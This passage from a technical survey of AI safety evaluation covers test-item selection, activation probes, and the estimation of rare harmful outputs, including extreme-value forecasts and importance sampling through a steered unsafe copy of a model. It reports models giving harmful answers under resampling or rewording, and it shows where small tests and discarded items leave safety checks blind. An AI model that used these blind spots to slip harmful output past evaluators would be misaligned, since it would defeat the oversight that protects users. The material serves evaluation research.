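The table gives averages over five benchmarks. For the first row, the researchers drew the calibration models from the 30 oldest and tested on the others. For the other rows, they chose the calibration models at random.

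| Items | Rank correlation, random | Rank correlation, tinyBenchmarks | Rank correlation, RepCore | Score error, random (points) | Score error, tinyBenchmarks (points) | Score error, RepCore (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, older calibration models | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.853 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.951 | 0.954 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.975 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

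RepCore ranked models slightly better than the alternatives, but its scores were no more accurate than those of tinyBenchmarks. With 200 items, random selection did nearly as well. To isolate the effect of the activations, the researchers also grouped items by the calibration models' passes and failures instead, keeping the same regression. With 30 items, this raised the average error from 4.9 to 5.5 points. Using only strong calibration models had a larger effect, raising the error to 9.2 points.

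None of the five benchmarks tests safety. On a refusal benchmark where all ten calibration models pass most items, the regression would have to predict the same result for all those items, and the network would have few failures to learn from.

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the target model's activations and needs no calibration models. It records the activations at a middle layer just before the model starts to answer, then divides the items into equal-sized groups so that items in the same group have similar activations. Following Neyman's rule, it samples more from groups whose results vary most, estimating the variation as results come in. Within each group, it picks items so that the model's confidence in its answers has about the same distribution in the sample as in the whole group.

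This last step requires the model to answer every item, so AcTracer reduces the number of answers that need judging but not the number the model has to generate. AcTracer also picks the items within a group by a fixed rule instead of at random, so its estimate can be biased.

The researchers tested AcTracer on seven datasets with five models, and it had the lowest error in 26 of 32 combinations of model and task. They compared it with five other selection methods but not with a plain random sample, and they used median errors, as Kossen and colleagues did. One of its weakest results was on TruthfulQA, the dataset closest to a safety test. AcTracer's error when scoring Llama 2 for truthfulness was more than twice that of the best alternative, though it was the most accurate method for the other three models tested on that task.

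### Redundant layers and probes

Once a model has processed a prompt, reading a probe at every layer takes almost no extra computation. It still makes sense to choose only a few, because their readings are largely redundant and a regression on dozens of similar probes can easily fit noise when the judged sample contains few failures.

The greedy rule for correlated benchmarks also works for probes. Once a probe at layer 16 has been selected, a weaker probe trained on a different kind of harm can improve the estimate more than a probe at layer 17 that is as accurate as the first.

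Probes for different harms may partly detect the same thing. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 categories of harm on two models and found high accuracy across categories and layers. But each probe only had to distinguish its category from ordinary harmless instructions, not from other harms. A single general signal of harm could make all 55 accurate, so an evaluator should check how strongly their scores correlate before combining them. The tests were also small, with ten harmful prompts per category and a tenth of the data held out.

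A middle layer is a reasonable place to start. Ashok and May found that early layers predicted behaviour poorly, and that whether middle or late layers predicted it better depended on the dataset. Huang, Song and colleagues report that switching AcTracer from the middle layer to the last reduced its accuracy by 22% on average, though the last layer was better in roughly a quarter of the cases. Their figures for Phi-4, one of the five models, are identical to those from a different experiment in the same paper, which looks like a copying error.

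Choosing the layer that does best on the target model's judged sample would bring back the winner's curse. An evaluator should choose the layers and probes beforehand using other models, then use the judged sample only to correct the estimate.

None of these studies selects a few probes to predict an aggregate safety score. To test the idea, researchers would need activations and full benchmark results from many models. They would have to hold some models out when fitting the predictor, compare each held-out model's estimated failure rate with its real one, and check whether the error is smaller than that of a random sample of test items with the same total cost. The 192 models in the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would be a good starting point, but outsiders can record activations only for the open ones.

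## Rare harmful outputs that a small test misses

Suppose a model fails on one query in 100,000. A test of 1,000 random queries will find no failures 99% of the time, so the evaluator will usually report a failure rate of 0%. Such a test estimates the average failure rate very accurately, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.01 percentage points. But if users send the model ten million queries, it will fail about 100 times. That would matter far more if the failures were usable instructions for a chemical weapon than if they were rude replies.

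A second model that fails once in ten million queries would almost always get the same test result. The evaluator would need about a million queries to see even ten failures from the first model.

Safety training makes harmful answers rare but doesn't eliminate them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models are used enough to produce behaviour that developers almost never see in testing. More realistic test prompts don't solve this. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), even OpenAI's simulation of deployment loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

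### Items that every earlier model passed

Selecting items for their predictive value can make rare failures even harder to find. If every calibration model passes an item, its results don't vary, so they can't distinguish one model from another or correlate with anything. IRT can't place such an item on the ability scale because, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, the fit keeps improving as the item's difficulty moves towards minus infinity.

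They dropped such items, and Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose results have a variance of 0.01 or less across models. With at most 82 models, a single differing result gives a variance of at least 0.012, so their rule removes only items on which all the models agree. Methods that keep such items may still never run them. Neyman's rule gives no tests to a group whose results don't vary, and DISCO selects items on which models disagree.

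This makes sense for ranking models that resemble the earlier ones, but 192 passes in a row don't guarantee another. Even if the next model were a random draw from the same population, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of failing the item would be about 1.5%. That limit doesn't apply to a model trained in a new way. The discarded items may also include some of the most serious requests, since developers probably train hardest on those.

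Suppose every calibration model passed the same 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and a new version fails ten of those 200 because fine-tuning damaged its refusals of one kind of request. A test chosen from the other 800 items can't find any of these failures. A random sample of 25 items from the whole benchmark has a 22% chance of finding at least one, and a sample of 100 has a 65% chance. The ten failures change the full score by one percentage point, so an evaluator who looks only at the average could overlook them even after running every item.

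### What one safe answer hides

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply with it later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to trick them. They collected one answer per request at temperature zero, then 10,000 answers with ordinary random sampling.

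| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these answers may be safe ones that the judge, a language model, wrongly flagged as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. The actual judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but it could have made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

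Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used temperature zero, so a pass in their data doesn't rule out a small chance of a harmful answer when the model samples at random.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use these small chances to predict failures that a test has not found. They define a query's elicitation probability, $p$, as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Two queries can both get safe answers in a test even if one is a thousand times as likely as the other to get a harmful answer later.

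Their method first turns each probability into a score that spreads out very small values:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share $S$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a simple rule when $\psi$ is high:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Only about one query in $n$ should score as high as the worst of $n$ queries, so they set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score:

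$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides $-\ln p$ for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries gives a probability of one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is 13.8/9.2 = 1.5.

| Number of queries | $-\ln p$ for the worst query | Forecast elicitation probability |
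|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.8 | 16% |

The forecast is sensitive to the fit. If the fitted probability at 1,000 queries were a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries with a probability above some threshold, which they call the behaviour frequency. A third measure, aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one answer:

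$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, it is 63%.

In their main experiments, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries determined the shape of the tail. The table shows average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

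| Forecast | Error, extreme-value fit | Error, normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value fit is clearly better than the normal fit, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. The extreme-value fit underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit. Overestimates are safer, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

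Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions. This takes a single pass through the model, but the model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a telling keyword. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. However, this took at least a million answers, far more than a short test would use.

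The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues study only the effect of increasing the number of queries, and they acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. A forecast based on today's attacks is of little use for predicting the risk from new kinds of attack. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the last row of the worked example extrapolates ten times further.

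### Estimating the small probabilities themselves

In an earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate very small probabilities without having to observe the event. They fed random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The chosen tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, based on 4.3 billion random inputs, but each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

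They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for this with weights, as in active testing.
- **Activation extrapolation** records activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often activations from the same distribution would produce the rare output. The better version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them across inputs. This turns 65,000 real examples into about 4 billion artificial ones.

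Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. A simpler extrapolation modeled the gap between the target token's score and the highest score as a normal distribution. It was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

Importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton made those zeros usable by adjusting all their estimates with the true probabilities, which would be impossible in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scores the estimates without this adjustment and proposes a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could become six steps with a 10% chance each. On similarly small models, this method was often the most accurate when overestimates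 and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety evaluator might reasonably prefer.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from the five larger models in the earlier table. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a direction, like those used in probes, to its activations. They then sampled answers from the copy and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

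Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a request 0.01% of the time and the copy does so 10% of the time. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.01%. An ordinary sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. In the study, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

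The choice of queries matters because rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, but one rewording raised this to 19%. They could still predict the worst query in a new set, but they used 30% of the reworded requests as the test and the other 70% as the simulated deployment, so the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test and came from the same source.

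*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates the chance of severe resource consumption in ten open models and two commercial frontier models. Its estimates vary substantially between prompt distributions.

### What a small test can support

An evaluator who finds no failures can still give an upper bound on the failure rate. If none of $n$ random queries fails, the 95% upper bound is about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

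| Random queries without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The bound applies only to the distribution the evaluator drew the queries from, and only if the model is tested with the same settings it uses in deployment. It doesn't apply to adaptive tests, because their items aren't a random sample.

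The judge also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers, a test of 300,000 queries will produce about 300 false alarms. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries would produce about three real failures in the same test, so people would have to check the flagged answers.

An evaluator can get a tighter bound on one source of risk by testing it separately. Suppose attempts to trick the model make up 0.1% of queries, and the model resists all 1,000 attempts in a random sample. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on such attempts is at most 0.3%, so they cause at most 30 failures per ten million queries on average. This calculation requires knowing how common the attempts are, and the other 99.9% of queries need their own test.

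It also makes sense to reserve part of a short test for items where a harmful answer could have severe consequences, even if those items don't help predict the score. Methods that select items for predictive value don't account for severity, and yes-or-no scoring discards it. Spagliardi and colleagues count any answer below the judge's highest safety rating as unsafe, so a slight lapse counts as much as complete instructions for a weapon. They suggest using the resources saved by shorter tests to cover more benchmarks, but some could also go to items that the selection methods leave out.

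In the example with ten new failures among 200 discarded items, a selected test of 100 items would find none of them. Replacing 30 of its items with random ones from the 200 would give an 81% chance of finding at least one. This would cut the main test to 70 items, which would increase its standard error by about a fifth if the items were randomly sampled. The increase would probably be smaller for selected items, because the last items selected add the least information.

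The evaluator should report the reserved items separately, since adding them to the average without weights would bias it. A single failure among them would justify running the rest of the 200 items. For the few most dangerous requests, sampling many answers to each one may be more useful than adding items, since a harmful answer that the model gives 1% of the time will usually appear within a few hundred tries.
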